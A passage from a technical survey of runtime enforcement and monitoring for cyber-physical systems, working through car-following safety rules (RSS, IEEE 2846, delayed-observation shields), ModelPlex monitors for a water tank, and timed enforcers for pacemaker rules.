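| 15.00 | 55.6 | 15.0 | | |

The car may accelerate only when the gap is over 100 metres, and may cruise only when the gap is at least 70 metres. At the end of the run, it is still slightly faster than the lead car but slowing down. The gap is then more than five times what the rule requires.

The enforcer took 15.098 seconds to process this 15-second run on a computer with an Intel i5 processor, and its average response time was 4.67 milliseconds per event. At the highest speed in the run, the car moves only 9 centimetres in that time. Sarwar and colleagues call the overhead negligible, which seems fair for the average. But the safety of a brake command depends on the slowest response, and an average over one run doesn't show how slow that could be.

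### Where the foresight comes from

The enforcer computes at most one second ahead, which is far too little to stop a fast car. The thresholds in the automaton make up for this. Sarwar and colleagues derived them before the run from a curve that gives the highest safe speed at each gap d:

v_safe = √(v_f² + 2K(d − 10)),

where v_f is the lead car's speed and K is the strongest braking available, which they set at 6 m/s². The curve requires the follower to be able to slow down to the lead car's speed within d − 10 metres. If the lead car keeps its speed, this is stricter than necessary, because the lead car also moves forward in the meantime. The curve is exactly right if the lead car brakes to a stop at K and the follower brakes equally hard from the same instant.

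The thresholds matter more because the formal condition for enforceability is weak. It requires only that in every state that complies with the rule, some command leads to another compliant state. In a hybrid automaton, commands take effect instantly, and "continue as before" counts as a command. If the automaton's only limit were the 10-metre gap, a car 11 metres behind the lead car and closing at 20 m/s would meet the condition, although it is certain to break the rule a twentieth of a second later. When writing the automaton, a designer therefore has to exclude states that make a violation unavoidable.

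### When the lead car brakes

The guarantee covers only the motion that the automaton describes, and in the example the lead car never changes speed. Now let both cars drive at 50 km/h, 15 metres apart. The rule holds, and the curve would even allow the follower to drive at 57 km/h. The lead car then brakes at 8 m/s². The follower brakes at the same instant, but only at 3 m/s², which is the limit Sarwar and colleagues give for acceleration and deceleration in their example (though they use 6 m/s² for the curve). Before stopping, the lead car travels

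13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 12 m,

and the follower needs

13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 32 m.

The gap would have to shrink by about 20 metres, but it is only 15 metres long. The follower breaks the 10-metre rule after 1.4 seconds and hits the lead car after 2.8 seconds, at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

No enforcer could have prevented the collision once the lead car started to brake, because the follower was already braking as hard as it could. The follower needed a gap of just over 20 metres to avoid the collision and just over 30 to obey the rule. With brakes that deliver 6 m/s², the gap would have shrunk by only 4 metres and the follower would have obeyed the rule, but with a reaction time of half a second the gap would have shrunk by another 7 metres.

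### From a rule on states to a rule on commands

The same rule about gaps therefore permits different commands depending on what the lead car may do. This holds for any plant whose state depends only on its starting state, past commands and past disturbances. A disturbance is anything the commands don't determine, such as a gust of wind or another car's braking.

Write xₜ for the state at tick t, uₜ for the command and wₜ for the disturbance. A model M specifies the possible starting states, the possible sequences of disturbances, and a function f that gives the next state:

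xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ).

Let P be a safety property on states. Define P_M as the set of command sequences that satisfy P for every starting state and every sequence of disturbances in the model. Then P_M is also a safety property.

To prove this, take a command sequence u that isn't in P_M. For some starting state and some disturbances, u produces states that violate P. Since P is a safety property, the states x₀, …, xₙ form a bad prefix for some n. These states depend only on the starting state, the first n disturbances and the first n commands. Any command sequence that begins with the same n commands therefore produces the same bad prefix with the same starting state and disturbances, so it isn't in P_M either. The first n commands of u are thus a bad prefix of P_M.

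Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023) take a similar step for games with finitely many states in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*. The moves of the controller and the environment together determine the sequence of states, so a winning condition on states can be rewritten as a condition on moves. If the original is a safety condition, the rewritten condition is too.

P is a fact about the road, but P_M depends on M. Suppose both cars again drive at 50 km/h, now 55 metres apart, and the follower can brake at 3 m/s². It may cruise for some number of one-second ticks, then must brake until it stops. How long may it cruise if the gap must stay above 10 metres?

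| Model of the lead car | Ticks of cruising that the command rule permits |
|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | Any number |
| May brake at up to 5 m/s² | 2 |
| May brake at up to 8 m/s² | 1 |

The commands "cruise, cruise, cruise" are therefore legal under the first model but form a bad prefix under the other two. Allowing more disturbances in the model never makes more command sequences legal, because each sequence must then be safe in more cases. If the model allows too few disturbances, the car may crash even though the checker enforces its command rule perfectly.

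A rule on commands alone is also very restrictive, because the checker can't account for what the lead car does. In the last row of the table, the follower has to brake to a stop after one second even if the lead car never brakes. If the checker gets a new reading of the gap at every tick, it can permit another tick of cruising whenever the gap is still large enough. It then checks each command against all the states consistent with the readings so far, and it still needs the model to work out what may happen next.

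### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known way of stating assumptions about other drivers is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims for a car that never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It doesn't aim to prevent every accident, because no car on the road can do that. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, can't stop its neighbours from steering into it. The paper bases this aim on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

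For a car behind another in the same lane, the safe distance has to cover the following worst case. The lead car brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The follower accelerates as hard as it is allowed to throughout its response time and only then begins to brake. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the highest acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking that the rear car guarantees, and b_f is the hardest braking that it assumes of the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's braking distance. For the two cars at 50 km/h, with braking rates of 3 and 8 m/s², a response time of half a second and an acceleration of up to 3 m/s², the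 safe gap is about 35 metres.

The proof compares the two cars' speeds. If they are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end. This argument requires b_r to be smaller than b_f, and the formula can give a wrong answer otherwise. For example, suppose the rear car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² with no response time, while the front car drives at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Both need 25 metres to stop, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car gains 8.3 metres on the front car before their speeds are equal. This matters because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a larger b_r for robotic cars, which may brake better than human drivers.

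The formula comes with a rule called the proper response. When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car may take its response time but must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not start again while the gap is unsafe. An induction over these episodes shows that the rear car never hits the front car, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_f or drives backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distances and responses for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

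Rules for different cars also combine easily in a single lane, unlike some of the separate enforcers for industrial controllers. A checker can work out the proper response to each car separately and apply the lowest limit on acceleration. This works because each response only sets an upper limit on acceleration. If a car also had to speed up when another approached from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

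### What the standards specify

RSS leaves the values of its parameters to regulators. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions a safety model has to include. An overview that IEEE (2022) released shortly before the standard was published defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each scenario it covers, the standard names the quantities that need a limit. When a car follows another, the model has to assume a limit on how hard the car in front may brake. The overview writes this limit as β_max and gives no number for it.

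The same overview found only two precedents in regulation. A German rule allows designers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, although this concerns the automated car's own braking. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, gives methods for finding suitable values. IEEE has also amended the standard to cover lane changes and more types of road user, and the approved draft was on sale by May 2026 (IEEE, 2026).

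IEEE excludes errors in perception and prediction from the scope of its standard and notes that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car could therefore use every required assumption and still crash because its radar placed the lead car five metres too far ahead.

### Keeping a fail-safe trajectory ready

One formula is enough for two cars in a lane, but at a junction a checker may have to work out which manoeuvres are safe while the car is driving. The fail-safe method for vehicles approaching obstacles, in which the car always keeps a verified manoeuvre to a safe state in reserve, extends to moving traffic through set-based prediction. For each future moment, the checker computes every place that another road user could occupy under the assumptions, and the fail-safe manoeuvre has to stay clear of all of them. If the lead car is driving at 50 km/h and may brake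 at up to 8 m/s², its rear bumper will be at least 9.9 metres further on after one second, and at least 12.1 metres once it has had time to stop.

The intended manoeuvre can be more optimistic than the fail-safe one. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that proposes a driving behaviour supplies both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe trajectory. The verifier checks the fail-safe trajectory against the worst-case positions of other road users. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, when a check fails, the planner shifts the intended acceleration step by step towards the fail-safe acceleration until the combination passes.

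*SanDRA* (2025) applies set-based checks to a car whose driving decisions come from a large language model. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to discard options that break traffic rules, and the full sets of possible movements to exclude collisions. Even if the language model is unreliable, the car is guaranteed to remain in a safe state as long as other drivers' behaviour is consistent with the assumed traffic rules and motion model.

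### How bad a case to assume

The main objection to worst-case assumptions is that they make normal driving impossible. Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower has a response time of half a second, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s². The RSS formula gives these gaps:

| Hardest braking assumed of the lead car | Safe gap | Time to cover it at 30 m/s |
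|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 25 m | 0.8 s |
| 8 m/s² | 58 m | 1.9 s |
| 10 m/s² | 70 m | 2.3 s |
| No limit | 115 m | 3.8 s |

With no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with a normal flow of traffic. Pedestrians are a harder case. The literature review that accompanied the IEEE standard found maximum speeds from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running. A checker set to allow for every person on the pavement running into the road at 12.4 m/s would hardly let a car move in a town.

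The reply is to choose reasonable limits, as human drivers do, and to have regulators set them. The limits can vary with conditions such as rain or ice. The opposite objection is that someone will exceed any such limit. A lead car that runs into a stationary lorry slows down much faster than 10 m/s², and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. They accept this because their goal is to avoid causing accidents rather than to avoid all accidents. That goal is defensible, but it changes what the checker enforces. Given accurate readings, the checker can enforce "the car brakes whenever the gap is below d_min", but this guarantees "no collision" only if the other driver stays within the limits.

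Another possible reply is to drop worst cases and rely on statistics from test drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this takes too much driving. To show that a car causes fewer than one fatal accident per billion hours, a developer would need about a billion hours of data, or thirty billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and would have to collect it again after every software change. A developer who uses a model with explicit limits needs less evidence about the planning software, but still needs evidence about the limits, such as how hard drivers brake. The IEEE review covered 30 technical documents on such questions and reported gaps, including little data from some parts of the world.

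### Late readings

So far we have assumed that the checker's readings are up to date, but cameras, image processing and radio links all add delay. If a reading of the gap is half a second old, the lead car may already have been braking for half a second, and at 50 km/h the follower needs about 7 metres more space.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes shields that work with delayed readings. If readings arrive δ ticks late, the shield has the state from δ ticks ago and the δ commands sent since then. It uses these to compute every state the vehicle might now be in, and permits a command only if the command is safe in all of them. The shield therefore has to store the last δ commands, whereas a shield with current readings needs only the present state.

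A straightforward calculation treats each combination of an old state and a queue of commands as a new state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use a method by Chen and others that adds one tick of delay at a time. A state that is unsafe with a delay of one tick is also unsafe with two, so the program can discard it before calculating the results for the longer delay.

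When the shield has to replace a command, it can rate states by either of two measures: the longest delay under which the state would still be safe, or the smallest number of steps from the state to a collision. Since the current state is unknown, the shield picks the command with the best average rating over all possible current states. In the tests, the two measures mostly led to the same choices.

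Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driving program they had modified to be reckless. In the first scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The researchers modelled time in half-second steps, positions 2 metres apart and accelerations of 2 m/s² in either direction, and they deliberately underestimated the brakes. The shield prevented collisions in every run, with various starting positions and speeds. With longer delays, it made the car brake earlier and also switched on and off several times in one approach. It braked in case the other car made the most dangerous move possible, and released the brakes when a later reading showed that the other car hadn't done so.

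In the second scenario, a pedestrian near a crossing could move one metre per tick in any direction. The shield sometimes reached states for which it had no permitted command, because the model's grid only approximated the simulator's continuous motion. The car never violated the rule in these runs, but the proof does not apply in such states. Computing the shield for the junction took 13 seconds for a delay of one tick, 48 seconds for two and 167 seconds for three.

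Another test measured how much delay reduces performance. A robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent any contact. Over 2,000 steps, the robot collected 42.5 treasures on average with no delay and 26.8 with a delay of three steps. The shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122.

In later work, Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, adds shields that work with probabilities, tested on a simulated car in a car park. For continuous motion, *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) has the safety filter predict what state the vehicle will be in when a delayed command takes effect, and *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) deals with delays that are missing from the model.

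Readings can also be wrong instead of late, and allowing for that takes computing time. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares shields that track how likely each state is. On the TaxiNet benchmark, a simple version needed 9.4 microseconds per decision and the most thorough one needed 83 milliseconds. On a larger benchmark, the thorough version was infeasible. Readings get older while the checker computes, and a car at 20 m/s travels 1.7 metres in 83 milliseconds.

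### Delay and lookahead

A controller that gets its readings late seems to be in the same position as one whose opponent sees some number of its moves in advance, because both must commit to a move before knowing what the opponent has done. Theorists have studied the second situation since the 1970s, in what are now called delay games. If the two situations were equivalent, results about delay games would apply directly to late readings.

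Fränzle and colleagues proved that a controller can guarantee a win with a delay of δ exactly when it can guarantee a win against an opponent with a lookahead of δ/2. The lookahead is half the delay because the delay counts both players' moves and the lookahead only one player's. This result settled some open questions about late readings. For example, deciding whether a controller can keep a safety rule under every possible delay is PSPACE-complete. Some games that take only about n symbols to describe are winnable with a delay of 2ⁿ but not with a delay of 2ⁿ + 2.

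The equivalence fails for the controller's opponent, the environment. In an example from Fränzle and colleagues, the controller must choose heads or tails for its second move before it learns the environment's first move. The environment wins if its first move matches the controller's second. With lookahead, the environment sees the controller's choice before moving, so it always wins. In the game with late readings, it can't see that choice, so it has no strategy that always wins. The controller has none either, because the environment's move could match any fixed choice, but each can win half the time by tossing a coin.

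On a road, the two moves could be two drivers each swerving left or right to avoid the other. A driver doesn't normally know which commands are waiting in another car's queue, so lookahead gives that driver too much information. The extra information doesn't matter to a checker that has to prevent every collision the model allows, because the checker must be safe even if the other driver guesses the commands correctly, but it does affect estimates of risk. Fränzle and colleagues found games that a controller with late readings wins with probability 1 by choosing at random, although it is certain to lose the corresponding game against an opponent with lookahead.

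## Checking that the machine behaves as its model says

A shield for a car guarantees safety only while the car and its surroundings behave as the model allows. A checker can test this only as the machine runs. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive tests for the real machine from a model that already has a safety proof. If the tests pass, the proof also covers the real run up to that point.

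### A water tank with a safety proof

Their running example is a tank whose controller sets the net flow f to anything from −1 litre per second (draining) to 1 (filling). The level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m, and at most ε seconds pass between two decisions by the controller. The model is a hybrid program, a short program that contains differential equations as well as commands. It is a loop that repeats three steps any number of times:

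1. The controller picks any flow f from −1 up to a limit of (m − x)/ε.
2. The clock t restarts, written "t := 0".
3. The level changes at rate f for up to ε seconds, without falling below zero.

The upper limit on f keeps the level from exceeding m before the next decision. If m is 10 litres, the level is 9 and ε is 2 seconds, the highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres per second, which brings the level to 10 in those 2 seconds.

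Mitsch and Platzer state the safety claim in differential dynamic logic, where [α]P means that P holds after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one run. They proved that if the level starts between 0 and m, every run of the model keeps it there. The model leaves the filling strategy open, so the real controller can use any strategy that chooses only flows the model permits.

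### From the program to arithmetic

A device that only tests whether the level is between 0 and m detects an overflow after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer instead compare two successive samples. Write x for the level in the earlier sample, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the level, flow and elapsed time in the later one. The samples fit the model if some run leads from one to the other:

⟨model⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺).

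A small device can't search through all runs of a program with loops and differential equations. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, therefore simplifies the condition before the machine starts:

1. It removes the loop. A single pass is one of the runs the loop allows, so it is enough to find a single pass that explains the samples.
2. It turns the controller's choice into the condition that there is a flow f with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
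3. It solves the differential equation. After T seconds the level is x + fT, so there must be a duration T that leads to x⁺, with the level at or above zero and the clock at or below ε throughout.
4. It fills in the unknowns from the later sample, which gives f = f⁺ and T = t⁺.
5. It removes the phrase "throughout". The level changes at a constant rate, so if it isn't negative at either end, it isn't negative in between.

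What remains is plain arithmetic:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

If the level was 9 litres and the flow 0.5 litres per second, a reading taken two seconds later has to be exactly 10 litres. Readings of 9.9 and 10.1 both fail. If a sample goes missing and the next one arrives after more than ε seconds, the condition on t⁺ fails.

People can easily make mistakes when deriving such conditions by hand. For example, someone who sees "t := 0" in the program might require t⁺ = 0, although the clock keeps running after the reset. The prover also produces a proof that its formula is correct. Evaluating the formula takes time proportional to its length, but deciding whether such formulas are always true is doubly exponential in general, so it makes sense to do the proving in advance.

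### Three monitors

Mitsch and Platzer call their tests monitors, and derive three kinds:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it tests | Condition on the tank's flow or level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | When a new sample arrives | Whether the model can explain the change since the last sample | All the conditions above |
| Controller monitor | Before a command reaches the actuator | Whether the model's controller could have chosen this command | −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε |
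| Prediction monitor | Before a command reaches the actuator | Whether the plant stays safe until the next cycle even if it deviates from the model by a bounded amount | As for the controller monitor, but with f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ |

The last condition applies if the real flow may differ from the commanded flow by up to δ. The level then rises by at most (f⁺ + δ)ε in one cycle, and this rise must not exceed m − x. With δ = 0.05 litres per second, the highest permitted flow when the level is 9 litres falls from 0.5 to 0.45 litres per second.

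The controller monitor also works for controllers that nobody can analyse. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses ModelPlex to check a controller from its inputs and outputs alone. In a small example, a car at position p must avoid an obstacle at position zero. The car sets its velocity v⁺ once every T seconds, and the main condition is p + Tv⁺ > 0. If the car is 5 metres from the obstacle and T is half a second, it may approach at any speed below 10 m/s.

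### What passing the tests proves

The main theorem has three premises: the model has a safety proof, the first sample satisfies the proof's starting conditions, and every pair of successive samples passes the model monitor. It follows that every sample satisfies the safety condition.

The proof is by induction. Each pair that passes corresponds to a run of the model. Because the model is a loop, these runs join into one longer run, which the safety proof covers because it covers all runs of the model. Quantities that the model treats as constant, such as the tank's maximum level, must really be constant, but irrelevant ones, such as the water's temperature, may vary.

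The theorem covers only the sampled states. The level might surge to 10.3 litres and drop back before the next reading, and both samples would pass. Mitsch and Platzer point out that samples can't rule this out without a bound on how far the real motion may deviate from the model. The theorem also doesn't cover the next cycle. If a command passes the controller monitor, the next cycle is safe as long as the plant follows the model exactly. If the command also passes the prediction monitor, the next cycle is safe even if the plant deviates from the model by up to δ.

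### After a failed test

When a command fails the controller monitor, the checker discards it before it has any physical effect and sends a fallback, such as draining the tank at the full rate. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) proved in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that this replacement preserves the safety invariant if the fallback is a command that the model's controller could have chosen.

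A failure of the model monitor is more serious because the monitor detects it only after the physical change has happened. Suppose the level is 9 litres, the controller sets a legal flow of 0.5 litres per second, and a leaking inlet adds another 0.05. The level passes 10 litres after about 1.8 seconds, but the next reading arrives after 2 seconds. For this case, Mitsch and Platzer proved only that the fallback would have preserved the invariant if it had started at the beginning of the failed cycle and the plant had followed the model from then on, but a checker detects the failure too late to start the fallback at that point.

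The fallback therefore needs a margin, which the prediction monitor supplies. In the example, the leak can add at most δε = 0.1 litres before the next reading, so the controller must leave that much room. The fallback must also be stronger than the disturbance. Full draining lowers the level as long as the unexpected inflow is below 1 litre per second. If the deviation is unbounded, no margin is large enough, and the fallback can only limit the damage.

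Mitsch and Platzer simulated both kinds of failure in a tank with a two-second cycle. At 4 seconds the controller monitor rejected an unsafe flow, and the fallback drained some of the water. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unexpected inflow of 0.05 disturbed the level. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because the commanded flow was legal. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. If such failures happen often, the model probably needs revising.

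### Noisy and missing measurements

The test x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ demands perfect equality, so on a real tank it would fail almost every time. One remedy is to include the expected errors in the model. Suppose the level sensor is off by at most u, the flow may be up to d times the commanded flow, and the controller's clock may run slow by a fraction c. The limit on the flow becomes

f ≤ (m − x_s − u)(1 − c) / (dε),

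where x_s is the measured level. With a reading of 9 litres, u = 0.1, d = 1.1 and c = 0.05, the highest permitted flow drops from 0.5 to 0.39 litres per second. This version of the model also lets the tank drain arbitrarily fast, so a harmless leak no longer triggers the fallback. The wider model causes fewer false alarms, but the controller has to fill the tank more cautiously.

Some quantities have no sensor. A car's controller commands an acceleration, but the actual acceleration differs if the wheels slip, and the checker can only estimate it afterwards from the change in speed. In the 2018 paper, the checker tests whether some actual acceleration within the assumed error would explain the readings.

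If sensors are noisy but each reading is within Δ of the true value, the monitor tests whether some value within Δ of the reading at the start of a cycle could lead, under the model, to some value within Δ of the reading at the end. This test is enough to keep the real machine safe if the controller chooses commands that are safe for every true value within Δ of its reading. The guarantee no longer holds if a sensor is stuck or off by more than Δ.

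A test that compares only consecutive readings can miss slow drift. In an example from Mitsch and Platzer, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another aircraft with an error of up to 0.1, so two readings can differ by up to 0.2. Suppose the readings are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70. Both consecutive pairs differ by less than 0.2, so they pass. But the first reading puts the true speed between 0.35 and 0.55, and the third puts it between 0.60 and 0.80, so the speed can't have been constant.

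The paper's remedy is for the monitor to store the range of true values that fit all readings so far, move that range according to the model, and narrow it with each new reading. In the example, the range after two readings is 0.5 to 0.55, and the third reading leaves it empty, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs to store only two numbers for this, however long the run.

In simulations of a water tank with a noisy sensor, the monitor was correct on 94% of the steps it passed, and it passed 93% of the steps it should have passed. For a train controller, the figures were 100% and 98%. With perfect sensors, the monitor classified every step correctly.

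### Larger systems

Real controllers have several modes and more variables than the tank, so their monitors are longer. In the 2016 paper, the controller monitor for the tank had 12 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, compared with 78 for cruise control, 108 for a ground robot and 163 for a system that enforces speed limits. KeYmaera X derived each monitor in under 25 seconds with its faster method. Noise can make the formulas much longer. In the 2018 paper, the monitor for a robot with noisy sensors had 10,980 operators. Removing the unknown true values from its formula took about 19 minutes, but this step, like the other derivations, happens before the machine runs.

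Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists applications that KeYmaera X has helped to verify, including obstacle avoidance for ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. These proofs are about models of the systems. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, tested how well such a model fits a full driving platform.

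Autoware is open-source software for self-driving cars. Ishii modelled the part that steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. The model leaves out the detailed control law and allows any steering and acceleration that keep the car near an arc to its next target point and leave it enough distance to reach the target speed. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that the car stays near the arc and that some sequence of commands brings it to the target. He wrote the monitors by hand and applied them to recordings of 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Each task was run in both a simple simulator and AWSIM, which has a physics engine.

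Ishii cut the recordings into stretches that each follow the car to one target point, over 2,600 of them from the simple simulator and about 2,000 from AWSIM. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Passed the tests and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Failed a test but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
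| Passed the tests but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Failed a test and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

No stretch passed all the tests and then missed its target at any tolerance Ishii tried. The proof shows only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware will choose them, so this result is partly empirical. At a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the share that passed and reached the target fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. These percentages exclude the tasks that produced no recording because planning or control had failed. Ishii ran the monitors after the drives and leaves using them to stop unsafe commands to future work.

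### Hidden faults

A model also lets a checker infer events that no sensor reports. Bollig calls a fault diagnosable if, whenever it occurs, the observations eventually rule out every run of the model without that fault.

Four small systems in his notes show how much this depends on the model. They can be recast as an actuator fault in which a valve's stem may snap, so that its motor turns without moving the valve. The checker receives a flow reading at every tick, and the reading is always "normal" while the stem is intact.

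| What the model allows after the stem snaps | Can the checker infer the fault? |
|---|---|
| The flow stays normal for one more tick, then is low forever | Yes, two ticks after the break |
| The flow stays normal forever | No |
| One reading is blank at the moment of the break, and later ones are normal | Yes, immediately |
| The flow stays normal for some finite time, then is low forever | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

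In the second row, a healthy valve and a broken one produce the same record, so better software couldn't tell them apart. An engineer would have to change the system, perhaps by commanding a small movement every hour and checking whether the flow changes. The last row describes a diagnosable fault, but a checker that has to act within a second can't rely on getting the diagnosis in time.

These inferences depend on the model listing every possible cause. If an empty supply tank can also cause low flow, a low reading no longer shows that the stem has snapped. A checker whose model leaves out the empty tank will still attribute the low flow to the valve.

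### Verdicts that depend on the model

A checker that has a model of the machine needs to consider only the continuations of a record that the model allows. A rule is monitorable relative to the model if, after every record the model allows, some allowed continuation leads to a final verdict.

In another example from Bollig, a system runs quietly for a while, then either a harmless event or an error occurs, and nothing happens after that. The rule is that no error ever occurs. A latch that operates once and either locks or shears fits this pattern. Without the model, a checker could never confirm that the latch won't shear, because it might still shear later. With the model, the verdict becomes "true" as soon as the latch locks, because the model rules out a later failure.

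With a model of the machine, a checker can sometimes reach a verdict on the rule that every stop request is eventually obeyed, which no finite record can decide alone. Suppose a motor's power switch can weld shut, a sensor reports this, and in the model a motor with a welded switch runs forever. If someone requests a stop after the switch has welded, the checker can report a violation immediately.

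Excluding continuations can also make a rule impossible to monitor. The rule "the pump runs again and again, or someone decommissions the machine at some point" is monitorable only because decommissioning would satisfy it. If the model rules out decommissioning, the checker can never reach a verdict.

### The model is also a claim

Formal proof can largely eliminate software errors from this arrangement. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) used three theorem provers to carry a safety proof from the model to the executable program, and evaluated the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. The physical model may still be inaccurate, so the monitors check it at runtime. Mitsch and Platzer concede in a footnote that "there will never quite be a perfect model" of a real system.

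One response is to loosen the model so that it covers more possible behaviours. *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Jiang, 2021) builds a tree of environment models, from detailed ones written by experts to very loose ones. It tests the design against the loosest model first and moves to more detailed ones only if the design fails, partly because experts can't easily interpret a failure in a very loose model. A looser model can still be wrong, though. The prediction monitor assumes only that the flow is within δ of f, rather than exactly f, and someone still has to justify δ. A monitor can test that bound too, but it detects a violation only after the flow has exceeded the bound.

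Passed tests also don't show that the model is right in conditions the machine hasn't met. Suppose a car's safety proof assumes that it can brake at 5 m/s², but its worn brakes can now manage only 3 m/s². If the driver never brakes harder than 2 m/s², every sample fits the model, and a year of test results would be the same with worn brakes as with good ones. The first failed test comes when the car needs full braking. If the car starts braking at 20 m/s, 40 metres from a wall, good brakes would just stop it in time, but with the worn ones it hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s.

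Regular brake tests would catch this fault because they make the machine do what the proof assumes it can do. But they cover only the conditions under which they are run. A full stop on a dry road in the afternoon is not evidence that the machine can stop on ice the next morning.

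## Pacing a heart on time, and promises with no deadline

A pacemaker can be dangerous when it sends no commands. An enforcer for a torque limit only has to block or change commands, but an enforcer for a pacemaker also has to count time and send a pulse itself when one is overdue.

The heart's upper chambers, the atria, normally contract before the lower chambers, the ventricles. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one lead in the right atrium and one in the right ventricle. Each lead senses natural beats and can deliver an electrical pulse when a beat doesn't come in time. An atrial or ventricular "event" below means either a natural beat or a pulse. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues list five rules for such a device in *Security of Pacemakers using Runtime Verification*. The settings in the table are round numbers for illustration, not medical values.

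| Rule | Timer | Setting | Ticks of 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device never paces both chambers at the same moment | None | | |
| A ventricular event follows each atrial event soon enough | Atrioventricular interval | At most 150 ms | 15 |
| An atrial event follows each ventricular event soon enough | Atrial escape interval | At most 850 ms | 85 |
| Ventricular events don't come too close together | Upper rate interval | At least 400 ms | 40 |
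| Ventricular events don't come too far apart | Lower rate interval | At most 1,000 ms | 100 |

The US Food and Drug Administration had recalled about 465,000 pacemakers because an attacker could make them pace too fast or drain their batteries. In response, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues proposed a wearable monitor that checks the rules from outside the body, using electrical signals at the skin. In their example, ventricular beats must be at least 900 time units apart. When beats arrive at 208 and 451, the monitor reports a violation at 451, but it can only warn the patient.

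### What the enforcer counts

An enforcer between the heart and the pacemaker can intervene. Pinisetty, Roop and others described the underlying method in a 2017 paper, and in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2021), Roop explains how it works for these five rules.

Each rule becomes a discrete timed automaton, a finite-state machine with clocks that count whole ticks. A transition can test a clock or reset it to zero. The automaton for the atrioventricular deadline has two normal states, "idle" and "waiting", and a violation state. An atrial event resets the clock and moves the automaton from idle to waiting. A ventricular event moves it back to idle. If the clock reaches 15 while the automaton is waiting and no ventricular event occurs on that tick, it enters the violation state.

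Suppose the atrium beats at tick 20, or 200 ms. From tick 21 to tick 34 the enforcer passes the pacemaker's output unchanged, because the deadline can still be met later. At tick 35 it first reads the heart's signals. If the ventricle hasn't beaten and the pacemaker sends no pulse, the enforcer changes "no pulse" to "pulse". To enforce the minimum interval between ventricular events, it removes pulses instead. In an example from Roop with a minimum of three ticks, the pacemaker sends four pulses and the enforcer passes only two.

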